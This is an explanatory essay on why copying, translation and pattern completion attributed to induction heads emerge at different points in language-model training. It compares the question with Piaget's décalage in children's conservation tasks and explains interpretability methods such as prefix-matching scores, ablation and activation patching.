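# Why in-context abilities credited to induction heads appear at different times in training

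## How an induction head works and how the onset of an ability is measured

In-context learning is a language model's use of information in its prompt to do a task, without any change to its weights. For example, given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, a model can often supply the missing translation. Part of the explanation may be the induction head, a component that completes repeated sequences. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in a text, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads might account for most in-context learning, including translation and abstract patterns.

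But these abilities appear at different times in training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks during the training of models from four families, and found that copying appeared first and translation much later. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar order in OLMo-2, a family of open models. At the earliest checkpoint, the models could already copy a label that recurs in the prompt, while the ability to choose a label by the item's class appeared last. If one kind of head produced all of these abilities, they should appear at about the same time, when that head forms.

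### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the computation, to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. It does this by reducing the loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. This procedure does not specifically target copying or translation. To find out when these abilities develop, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers saved at successive points in training. They measure training in tokens or in steps, where a step is one update of the weights.

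Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the vectors, so later layers can use what earlier ones wrote. Inside a layer, a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately, and attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one. A head does this by computing a query for the current position and a key for every position it can draw on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, give the standard rule, which for the attention weight from position $t$ to position $t'$ comes to

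$$a_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$ is a query, $k$ a key and $d$ the number of entries in each. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight, and the weights from any one position add up to 1. To say that a head "attends" to a position means only that the position gets a large weight. The head then adds to the current position a mixture of information from all the others, in proportion to their weights.

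### The induction circuit

An induction head cannot do its job alone. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and the two together form the induction circuit. Take the sequence A B C A B, after which the model has to predict the next token. The previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the current position's vector. Each position then carries its own token and a mark:

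| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | "after A" |
| 3 | C | "after B" |
| 4 | A | "after C" |
| 5 | B | "after A" |

At position 5 the current token is B. The induction head turns it into a query that matches the mark "after B". Only position 3 carries that mark, so most of the attention goes there. The head copies the token at position 3, C, into the vector at position 5, which raises the logit of C. One set of weights in the head determines where the attention goes, and another determines what the head copies. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Survives the Reset* that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean.

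In this simplest version, the mark at position 5 ("after A") plays no role. Olsson and colleagues also found heads that match on several preceding tokens, and the mark would matter for those heads.

The circuit needs two layers because a head computes its attention weights from the vectors at the two positions concerned, and in the first layer the vector at position 3 holds nothing about the B before it. A head in an earlier layer has to put that information there, so the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads. Because the circuit depends on two heads, half of it can exist before the whole circuit works.

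In a test on two-layer models, this simple rule did not account for a fair part of what the induction head did. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described the test in a comment published with the same paper. His group replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this undid. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding token undid 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a simple pattern based on exact matches undid about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens undid another 10%.

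Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand in an otherwise random network of 127 million parameters, then trained the network on 30 million words of English. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 70.5, compared with 88.4 for networks that started from random weights alone. Networks that inherited their inner layers from a model already trained on English reached 70.9, so early in training the hand-built circuit lowered perplexity about as much as the inherited layers did.

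However, researchers rarely analyse a head's circuit before calling it an induction head. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties that it must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching: the head attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated. The second is copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens excludes heads that merely favour a plausible continuation. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, and the same paper gives evidence that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, uses a different mechanism. In GPT-2, the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

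### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads among the hundreds of heads in a model, researchers give each one a prefix-matching score. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a sequence of $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again without the last one. The score is

$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

Position $s+i$ holds the second occurrence of token $i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed its first occurrence. So the score is the head's average attention, during the repeat, to the token that should come next.

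With $s=4$ and the tokens K L M N K L M, the repeat occupies positions 5 to 7. Suppose that a head has these attention weights (the numbers are invented):

| From | 1 (K) | 2 (L) | 3 (M) | 4 (N) | 5 (K) | 6 (L) | 7 (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (K) | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – |
| 6 (L) | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| 7 (M) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

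Only the bold entries count, so the score is their average, (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.60. They lie on a diagonal stripe, three places (in general $s-1$) back from the current position. A perfect previous-token head would put all its weight one place back and score zero. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows both stripes clearly in a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences. At step 120 every head had a negligible score. By step 200, as the loss dropped, the heads in the first layer had become previous-token heads and those in the next layer had become induction heads.

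A head that spread its attention evenly would already score 0.17 on the seven tokens above, so real tests use longer sequences. Fittschen and colleagues use sequences of 128 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once, and put chance at about 0.008. They call a head an induction head if it scores above 0.3. That cut-off is a convention, and scores of 0.3 in different studies may not be equivalent because the test varies. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens repeated once.

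The score also measures only where a head attends, which is half of the definition. A head can attend to C without raising C's logit much, so *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) pairs the score with a measure of how much the head's output contributes to the logit of the correct token.

### Extractive and abstractive tasks

Most of the abilities at issue are tested with few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples and then an unsolved one. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write such a prompt as

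$$[(x_1,y_1),\ldots,(x_N,y_N),\,x_q]$$

The model succeeds if it gives the highest probability to $y_q$, the answer that relates to $x_q$ as each $y$ relates to its $x$.

In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues give the example "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the answer is "pen", the first word of the second list. In an abstractive task, the answer isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. For example, the answer to "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo".

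The literal rule of the induction circuit can't solve even the extractive example. The last token is a colon, and the token after the previous colon was "foil", so a head that matched only on the colon would wrongly promote "foil". Crediting induction heads with few-shot tasks therefore requires assuming that they match more loosely, on meaning or on role in the pattern.

The two kinds of task can also overlap. When a task has only a few possible answers, the right one often appears among the solved examples, so a model can score points on a nominally abstractive task by repeating a label from those examples. Şahin and colleagues control for this with a second set of prompts in which no solved example has the same answer as the query.

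### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers ablate, or disable, a component to see what depends on it. The crudest method replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, which, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. The two methods can lead to different conclusions. When Fittschen and colleagues set the output of their model's first-layer perceptron to zero, the main previous-token head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and an induction head's prefix-matching score fell from 0.70 to 0.03. When they used the perceptron's average output instead, the values were 1.00 and 0.80. The heads needed only a signal from the perceptron that stays constant across texts. Ablation can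 also miss a component that matters if another component performs the same function and compensates for the loss.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Todd and colleagues first run a model on few-shot prompts for a task such as antonyms and record the average output of one attention head. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and run the model again with the recorded average in place of the head's own output. If the probability of the correct antonym rises from 0.10 to 0.40 (invented figures), the head has an effect of 0.30, which means its recorded output carries information about the task that the shuffled prompt lacks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats ablation as a special case of patching and generally recommends patching from another prompt, partly because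 this tends to keep the model closer to its normal range of states.

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, while patching of the kind that Todd and colleagues use tests whether it can produce the behaviour. Either result applies only to the checkpoint tested. Barez and colleagues stress that ablating an induction head in a finished model cannot establish that the circuit's formation caused an ability to develop. Establishing that requires intervening during training.

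### Onset and lag

The onset of an ability is the first checkpoint at which it passes a stated criterion, and the lag between two abilities is the amount of training between their onsets. Liu and colleagues consider two kinds of criterion. An absolute threshold is a fixed accuracy, such as 50%. A relative threshold is a fraction of the best accuracy that the model ever reaches on that task. Here are invented results for one model:

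| Billions of training tokens | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, accuracy (%) | 20 | 52 | 60 | 70 | 95 |
| Translation, accuracy (%) | 5 | 30 | 55 | 58 | 60 |

With an absolute threshold of 50% accuracy, copying has its onset at 10 billion tokens and translation at 20 billion. With a threshold of 25%, both have their onset at 10 billion, and with a threshold of 70%, translation has no onset. A relative threshold of 80% of each task's best accuracy reverses the order. Translation reaches its threshold of 48% at 20 billion tokens, while copying reaches its threshold of 76% only at 80 billion, even though copying is more accurate than translation at every checkpoint.

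The absolute criterion is usually better for questions about mechanisms, because a model can meet a relative one while still doing the task badly. Liu and colleagues make this point to explain why the order in which their models learned tasks was consistent only under absolute thresholds. An absolute threshold must be above the score expected from guessing, which is much higher when there are two possible labels than when the model must produce a French word.

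The spacing of checkpoints limits what anyone can conclude about early abilities. Liu and colleagues sampled their models about every 20 billion tokens. In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If the timing was at all similar in Liu and colleagues' models, the circuit formed entirely before the first or second sample, and an ability that took twice as long as copying to develop could still seem to appear at the same time.

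Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it rises on a given prompt only when the right answer becomes more probable than every wrong one. Suppose that between two checkpoints the probability of the right answer goes from 0.05 to 0.40 while that of a wrong one falls from 0.90 to 0.45. The model has changed a great deal, but its accuracy on that prompt is zero at both checkpoints. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) separates four events in training that accuracy records as one, and the earliest happens while accuracy is still at chance. Accuracy can therefore start to rise well after the change inside the model that made the rise possible.

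## Conservation tasks in children and three explanations of a lag

Psychologists met a similar puzzle in children. An eight-year-old may accept that a ball of clay still contains the same amount of clay after someone rolls it into a sausage, but deny that it still weighs the same. Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same through such a change. The reasoning looks identical for amount and weight, since nobody has added or removed any clay, yet children usually get weight right about two years later than amount, and volume later still. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called such a lag a horizontal décalage. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Décalage* explains it as a child's inability to transfer conservation from one quantity to another.

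### The tasks and the usual ages

Every conservation task starts with two things that the child agrees are equal. The experimenter then changes the shape or arrangement of one while the child watches, and asks whether the two are still equal.

| Quantity | What the child first accepts as equal | What the experimenter does | Usual age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Two rows of counters, matched one to one | Spreads out or bunches up one row | 6–7 |
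| Liquid | Water in two identical glasses | Pours one glass into a wider or narrower one | 7–8 |
| Amount of clay | Two balls of clay | Reshapes one ball | 7–8 |
| Weight | Two balls of clay that balance on a scale | Reshapes one ball | 9–10 |
| Volume | Two balls of clay that raise the water in a glass equally | Reshapes one ball | 11–12 |

The ages for clay, weight and volume are Piaget's, as reported in *Modeling the child's development of cardinality* (Cara, 1990), and the balance comes from the description in Psychology Wiki. The age for volume is the least certain. Let's Learn Together's *Research on Student Learning* also gives 7 to 8 for liquid, but gives 13 to 14 for displaced volume. Many experimenters also ask the child for a reason and accept any of three: nobody added or removed anything, the change could be undone, or a gain in one dimension makes up for a loss in another.

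A single age hides a gradual change. Elkind repeated the clay tasks in 1961 with 25 children at each age from 5 to 11, and PSU Psychology's *elkind 1961* (2025) reproduces his success rates, in per cent:

| Age | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 19 | 51 | 70 | 72 | 86 | 94 | 92 |
| Weight | 21 | 52 | 51 | 44 | 73 | 89 | 78 |
| Volume | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 19 | 25 |

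The caption describes these as percentages of 25 children, but more than half of the figures do not correspond to a whole number of children, so they are probably percentages of answers. As with language models, the lag depends on the threshold. At 50%, amount and weight both have their onset at age 6. At 70%, amount has its onset at 7 and weight at 9, which is Piaget's two-year lag. Volume reaches neither threshold and is still only at 25% at age 11.

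### One structure and the resistance of contents

Piaget and Inhelder (1974), the English edition of a 1941 book, traces how children come to understand quantities of clay and dissolved sugar. According to the University of Geneva's summary of the original, its main conclusion is that children conserve physical quantities because they have built logical structures. Piaget used "structure" to mean a system of mental operations that a child can combine and reverse. A younger child who sees water rise in a narrow glass judges by the height alone and concludes that there is more water. An older child can imagine pouring the water back, or can recognize that the smaller width makes up for the greater height. The same operations apply to water, clay and weight, so a child who has the structure ought to pass all the tasks that need it.

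Piaget found that several abilities appear at around age 7 or 8, including number conservation and class inclusion, the understanding that a bunch of roses and tulips contains more flowers than roses. But he tested different abilities in different children, as Cara points out, so his averages could not show that they appear together in any one child. Rieben, de Ribaupierre and Lautrey later gave eight such tasks to the same 154 children, aged 6 to 12. They calculated rank correlations between the tasks, where 1 means two tasks put the children in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.50, with a median of 0.39. These are low values for tasks that supposedly depend on one structure, because twelve-year-olds do better than six-year-olds at almost everything, and that alone raises the correlations.

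This does not quite refute Piaget. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, note that he never claimed that all the abilities of a stage emerge at exactly the same time. He explained the lags by arguing that the intuitive character of amount, weight and volume makes the same logical operations easier or harder to apply, and that a child's logic still depends on the material before the age of 11 or 12. On this account, the structure is necessary for passing a task but not sufficient.

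Critics called this an ad hoc repair that described the lags without explaining them. The objection is strong if the only measure of a content's resistance is the age at which children overcome it. But Smith and colleagues (1985), in *On differentiation*, found that young children's concept of weight centres on how heavy a thing feels. A child with that concept could sensibly think that a ball becomes lighter when flattened, because it presses less on any one part of the hand. That would be a reason for weight to lag that doesn't depend on the pass rates.

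But content still matters at ages when, on Piaget's account, it no longer should. Cara cites a 1972 experiment in which 24 people had to decide what to turn over to test an if-then rule. 22 of them chose correctly when the rule concerned sealed letters and their stamps, but only 7 did when it concerned vowels and even numbers.

Baucal and Stepanovic (1999), in the *Genetic Epistemologist*, defended Piaget's answer and tested one of its implications, that tasks with the same content should be equally hard for a given child. They gave 72 schoolchildren three versions of the liquid task. The two glasses started with equal amounts of water in one version, more in the first glass in another, and more in the second glass in the third. Of the 72, 63 (87.5%) passed all three versions or failed all three. In a second experiment, 98 preschoolers took three versions of the number task, 100 young first-graders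 did the same with pearls, and 102 older first-graders did so with water. Across these three groups, 79.7% of the children were consistent.

Baucal and Stepanovic regard this as strong support for Piaget, but the rival explanations also predict consistency within a single content. The results also don't show that the lags between contents are small. Each child in the second experiment was tested on only one content, so the experiment did not measure lags within a child. If anything, the pass rates suggest a large lag. About 30% of the preschoolers, with a mean age of 5 years 11 months, passed all three number versions. Children almost two years older did only slightly better with water, at 34%.

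### Rival explanations from psychology

Some psychologists attributed children's failures to the test itself. Juan Pascual-Leone emphasised processing load. He argued that children fail a task when it requires them to keep more in mind at once than they can manage, and that this capacity grows with age. James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson blamed the procedure. When an adult deliberately stretches a row of counters and then asks about the row, the question seems to be about its length. In their 1975 experiment, which Cara describes in detail, a "naughty teddy" therefore escaped from a box and disarranged the counters as if by accident. The same 80 children took both this version and the standard one. With two equal rows, 54 children (67.5%) conserved number after the teddy's accident, compared with 33 (41%) when the experimenter moved the counters on purpose.

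The standard procedure may also mislead children because the experimenter asks the same question before and after the change, and a child may take the repetition as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Samuel and Bryant tested 252 children aged about five to eight with clay, counters and liquid. According to ShortCutsTV (2011), a teaching resource, most age groups did better on most of the materials when they heard the question only once, after the change.

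The easier versions may not test the same understanding. Neilson, Dockrell and McKechnie gave both number tasks to 128 children, and 80% conserved in the teddy version but 34% in the standard one. When children also had to give a valid reason to count as conserving, the rate for the teddy version fell to 25% and the difference between the versions disappeared. Cara suspects that the teddy changes the problem, so that a child only has to compare the two rows now on the table.

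Cara's other objection is about the lag itself. The tasks for amount and weight have the same procedure, so a child who is no longer misled by it in one should not be misled by it in the other. One possible answer, from Dockrell and colleagues, is that children rely on the experimenter's behaviour when they are unsure of the concept. In that case, the timing depends on when the child acquires a firm concept of weight, and the misleading procedure explains only the form of the wrong answer.

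Kurt Fischer's skill theory explains lags by proposing that children build skills separately in particular contexts and later combine them into more complex ones. Children can't do a task that needs a combined skill until they have built the component skills and joined them. Schonfeld's experiment in *The Child's Understanding of Correspondence Relations* (1990) bears on this idea, though he designed it to test Piaget's later work. He asked 64 children aged 4 to 7 to compare rows of red and green dots, which stood for sweets that two puppets had received. In the simple tasks, each puppet had one undivided row. In the others, each row had a morning half and an afternoon half, and the child had to say who had received more over the whole day. One puppet might be ahead in both halves, or each might be ahead in one. Schonfeld expected the undivided rows to be easiest to compare, and the divided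 rows to be hardest when each puppet was ahead in one half.

Every child could compare the halves correctly when asked about them separately, so the children had the component skills before the test of combining them began. Children who conserved number tended to do better on all the tasks, and a factor analysis, a statistical search for common sources of variation in the scores, found only one factor. This fits a general structure more naturally than separately built skills, but it is not decisive, because separate skills that all improve between the ages of 4 and 7 would produce the same pattern.

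Cara takes a position between these two. Based on his three experiments, he proposed that children apply a structure specific to number to increasingly complex objects. Children can first reproduce a single set, then compare two sets, and only later pass the standard conservation task, in which they must relate the pair of rows before the change to the pair after it.

The most radical alternative is that no general structure exists. Piaget derived the concept of number partly from classification, so children should not conserve number long before they understand class inclusion, but Charles Brainerd pointed out that they do. Gelman and Baillargeon report that most children conserve number by 6 or 7 but understand class inclusion only at 9 or 10. Children also do not all acquire these kinds of abilities in the same order. When Tomlinson-Keasey and colleagues followed 38 children over time,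 13 passed class inclusion before they conserved amount, 12 passed it afterwards, and 13 passed both at the same time. Gelman and Baillargeon conclude that psychologists should describe the development of each domain, such as number or classification, separately.

Number has an obvious advantage because children can count. Robert Siegler gave children aged 3 to 9 sets of 24 problems on number, liquid and clay, and they did much better on number. When he showed adults only the final arrangements, they were always right about number, often by counting, but right only about 60% of the time about liquid and clay. The children's results for liquid and clay were very similar, so any lag between those two was small. This similarity, together with Elkind's near tie between amount and weight at ages 5 and 6, makes it hard to believe that every quantity has its own mechanism.

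A training study by Gold also supports some sharing. Over eight trials, he had 29 children count the items in pairs of rows and then judge whether the numbers were equal. Afterwards, 22 conserved number on one standard task and 20 on another, while none of 19 control children did. Six weeks later, 22 of the 29 conserved number, 20 conserved quantities of beads and 19 conserved liquid, which can't be counted. Gelman and Baillargeon think such brief experience reveals an understanding the children already had.

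### The same explanations for a neural network

In a language model, the supposed general structure is the induction head, and the abilities that lag include translation from examples. Each of the psychological explanations has a counterpart in language models.

The task-demand explanation is that the induction heads already work, but the later task also requires something else. The model may not yet have learned the French word, or it may have to produce an answer, whereas copying only required repeating one. Piaget's resistance of contents and McGarrigle and Donaldson's misleading procedure are both explanations of this kind.

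According to the composition explanation, translation uses the induction heads together with another component that forms later. For example, the heads might match words by meaning, which they could do only once an earlier layer supplied a suitable representation of meaning. This explanation corresponds to Fischer's account of skills.

The misattribution explanation is that researchers credited induction heads with translating that other components do. Those components develop on their own schedule, so the lag needs no special cause. This corresponds to the view that the child has no general structure.

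The explanations predict different results for four interventions. In the table, the "late part" is whatever component translation still lacks at an early checkpoint.

| Intervention | Task-demand | Composition | Misattribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the induction heads once both abilities exist | Copying and translation both fail | Copying and translation both fail | Copying fails, translation survives |
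| Supply the late part at an early checkpoint | Little changes, unless it brings the missing knowledge | Translation appears early, provided that induction heads exist | Translation appears early, even without induction heads |
| Make the translation task easier | The lag shrinks or vanishes | The lag remains, unless the easier task bypasses the late part | Translation may come earlier, but not because induction heads have formed |
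| Prevent induction heads from forming | Neither ability develops normally | Neither ability develops normally | Copying does not develop normally, translation arrives on time |

Ablation and prevention can therefore expose a misattribution, but they cannot distinguish the other two explanations. That requires one of the middle two interventions, and even then the explanations may overlap, because a model's weights encode both its knowledge and its components. If one perceptron holds the French vocabulary, "the model lacks the knowledge" and "a component has not formed" describe the same fact. The distinction is clearer when the missing component has a general function, such as representing which task the examples demonstrate, and when another test shows that the model has already learned the words.

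Each intervention can also mislead. If translation needs induction heads to develop but not afterwards, ablating them in a finished model would miss that dependence. Preventing the heads from forming would reveal it, but may also delay translation simply by making the whole model worse. A fair comparison would suppress an equal number of other heads, or check abilities that nobody credits to induction. Preventing the heads from forming could also understate their role, because the network may learn to translate another way. If translation survives, that would show only that the heads are dispensable.

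Supplying a part early is more informative if it works than if it fails. A head from a late checkpoint developed alongside the layers around it, so it may not work with vectors from an early checkpoint even if it is the missing part. Making the task easier carries the risk Cara saw in the naughty teddy, that the new version is a different problem. For instance, if a researcher makes translation easier by listing possible answers in the prompt, the task becomes extractive, and a model might succeed by copying.

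Researchers can disable or replace parts of a network, which gives them two useful tests that are not possible with children. Psychologists cannot remove an eight-year-old's sense of reversibility to see whether conservation of weight disappears too, or give a five-year-old an adult's concept of weight and leave everything else unchanged. They can change the task, train the child or compare ages, which is why so much of their debate concerns what a pass or a failure means.

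Unlike a child's development, a network's training can also be repeated. Gold had to compare his 29 trained children with 19 others, who differed from them in many ways besides the training. A researcher can train a network again from the same initial weights, on the same texts in the same order, and change only whether induction heads can form.

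## Copying, translation and pattern completion credited to the same heads

The idea that one kind of head copies, translates and completes patterns comes from Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models made for the study to a model with 13 billion parameters, and saved checkpoints of each during a single training run. As evidence that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, they used measurements during training to connect the heads to a general ability to benefit from context, and a close look at three heads in the largest model to connect induction heads to translation and abstract patterns.

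### The jump in token-loss difference

To measure in-context learning without choosing a task, Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts early and late tokens of the same text. They ran every checkpoint on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and compared the average loss at the 50th token with the average loss at the 500th:

$$\Delta = \bar{L}_{50} - \bar{L}_{500}$$

They called this quantity (with the opposite sign) the in-context learning score. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) renamed it the token-loss difference because they found that it can diverge from accuracy on few-shot tasks. It is measured in nats, the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

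In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. In the small models the change came earlier, between 1 and 3 billion tokens. As the difference rose, the prefix-matching scores of some heads also rose sharply, and the loss curve showed a small bump. None of this happened in one-layer models. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the timing of these changes depends on the batch size and the length of the training texts, but not on the size of the model.

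To see what had improved, Olsson and colleagues compared the losses before and after the window on individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Most of the changes involved repetition. The models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would make the same mistake. This is only one passage, but it suggests that much of the jump was due to copying.

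The token-loss difference includes any benefit from distant context, such as names, topic and style, so it doesn't isolate a particular ability. It is also a poor measure of how well a model uses a short prompt. Five pairs of translated words usually take up fewer than 50 tokens, so a model that learned to use them would improve before position 50, and the measure would miss the gain. If its loss at position 50 fell as a result, the difference would shrink. Something like this may explain why models of very different sizes all ended up near 0.4 nats. The large models predicted better everywhere but gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

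The measure can rise when a model gets worse. Ablating most of the heads that were not induction heads increased it, probably because context had more room to improve the damaged models' predictions.

### Moving the window and disabling the heads

If induction heads cause the jump, making them easier to form should make the jump come sooner. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing how a head computes its keys. In a "smeared key" model, the key at position $j$ is a mixture of that position's own key and the one before it:

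$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it into a proportion between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, the key of C now contains part of the key of B. A query for B can therefore match the position of C without a previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction.

One-layer models with smeared keys did make the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models made it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might still have come at the usual time. But smearing gives every head information about the preceding token, so it may also help other mechanisms that use pairs of tokens. Olsson and colleagues also tested smearing only in models with one or two layers.

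In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) changed when induction heads form without changing the architecture. They estimated how much each training text contributed to the induction heads in the four smallest Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters), then repeated part of the training. When they duplicated the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed sooner. When they prevented the model from learning from those texts, the heads formed later or remained weaker during the period they studied. Doing the same with randomly chosen texts had almost no effect.

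The token-loss difference changed with the heads in both directions. Chen and colleagues compared the 500th token with the average of the first 50, so their values are not comparable with the 0.4 nats above. They concede that a hidden common cause remains possible, and repetition in the training data may be one. The influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and long strings of the same few characters. Any mechanism that exploits repetition helps predict such texts, so training on them might raise the token-loss difference partly through mechanisms other than these heads.

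The most direct evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from the small models at successive checkpoints, running more than 50,000 ablations. In models without perceptrons, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the window to the end of training. For small models with perceptrons, Olsson and colleagues consider the results only suggestive evidence that induction heads play a main role. A perceptron can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effects of removing each head separately may not add up to their joint contribution. In one six-layer model, removing a particular induction head had the opposite of the usual effect.

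The method also determines which head gets the credit. Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but kept the attention weights of all later heads as they were in the intact model. A previous-token head matters mainly because it directs the induction head's attention. With that attention fixed, removing the previous-token head does little damage, and the induction head gets the credit for what the two do together. This method is reasonable for identifying which heads deliver the copied token, but it is little help in working out which components had to form first.

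### Three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters

The largest model has 40 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,600 heads. Olsson and colleagues present three of these, one for each behaviour, which their co-author Chris Olah had found. They call them anecdotal examples. They mention having met many other induction heads that can translate, but don't report how many they examined or what share of induction heads can do it. These are the scores of the three heads on random tokens:

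| Behaviour | Layer | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern completion | 8 or 26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly a head's output favours the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues list the pattern-completing head under layer 8 but describe it as being in layer 26.

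The test text for the copying head was a paragraph from Harry Potter with its opening sentences repeated at the end. In the repeated sentences, the head attended to the earlier occurrence of the token that came next and raised that token's logit.

To test translation, Olsson and colleagues used the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen", followed by its French and German versions. As the model processed the French, the head attended to the English word whose meaning came next. Because the languages order their words differently, its attention only roughly followed the diagonal stripe that literal copying produces. The head's output raised the logit of the correct French word on balance, but not every time. They guess that later layers have to process the output further, in which case the head finds the word to translate and other components supply the translation.

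The translation head's copying score of 0.20 fits this guess, but it also makes the head a borderline induction head. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the copying score matters little for identifying induction heads, because almost all heads contribute to copying and only prefix matching clearly distinguishes induction heads from the rest. Yet Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which means that these heads attend to the right token but make it less likely.

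For the third behaviour, Olah wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". A month with an animal is labelled 0, a month with a fruit 1, a colour with an animal 2, and a colour with a fruit 3. At the colon, the head mostly attended to the labels of earlier lines of the same type. At "January bird", for example, it attended more to "April fish" than to "gray bird", which shares a word but belongs to another type. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right positions, compared with about 25% for a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels.

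The evidence for all three heads consists of attention patterns and direct logit attribution. Direct logit attribution converts a head's output straight into logits, ignoring any later layers, so it measures the head's direct contribution but not whether the model's performance depends on it. Olsson and colleagues didn't ablate any of the three heads to see whether translation or pattern completion got worse. They had no ablations for their full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size.

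### From exact matching to matching by similarity

Copying, translation and pattern completion all fit one formula. A literal induction head completes A B … A with B. Olsson and colleagues propose that more abstract heads complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in some representation inside the model. Literal copying is the special case in which the resemblance is exact, just as "translating" from English into English is copying.

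The same kind of head can match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Suppose the prompt is "My dog sleeps. Mon chien" and the next word should be "dort". A head that matches exact tokens needs an earlier position that follows "chien", and there isn't one. But the position of "sleeps" stores the information that the previous token was "dog". If earlier layers represent "dog" and "chien" by similar vectors, the query from "chien" will match that information and the head will attend to "sleeps". The model must then turn "sleeps" into "dort", either in the head's own output or in a later layer.

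Some invented numbers show how this could produce a lag. Let the match between "chien" and "after dog" have a score of 1.5 at an early checkpoint and 4 at a later one, and let each of nine other positions have a score of 1 at both. The rule for attention weights gives "sleeps" a weight of

$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5}+9e^{1}} \approx 0.15 \qquad\text{and later}\qquad \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+9e^{1}} \approx 0.69$$

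The head's weights can be identical at the two checkpoints, with only the representations of the two words changing between them. Literal copying could have worked all along.

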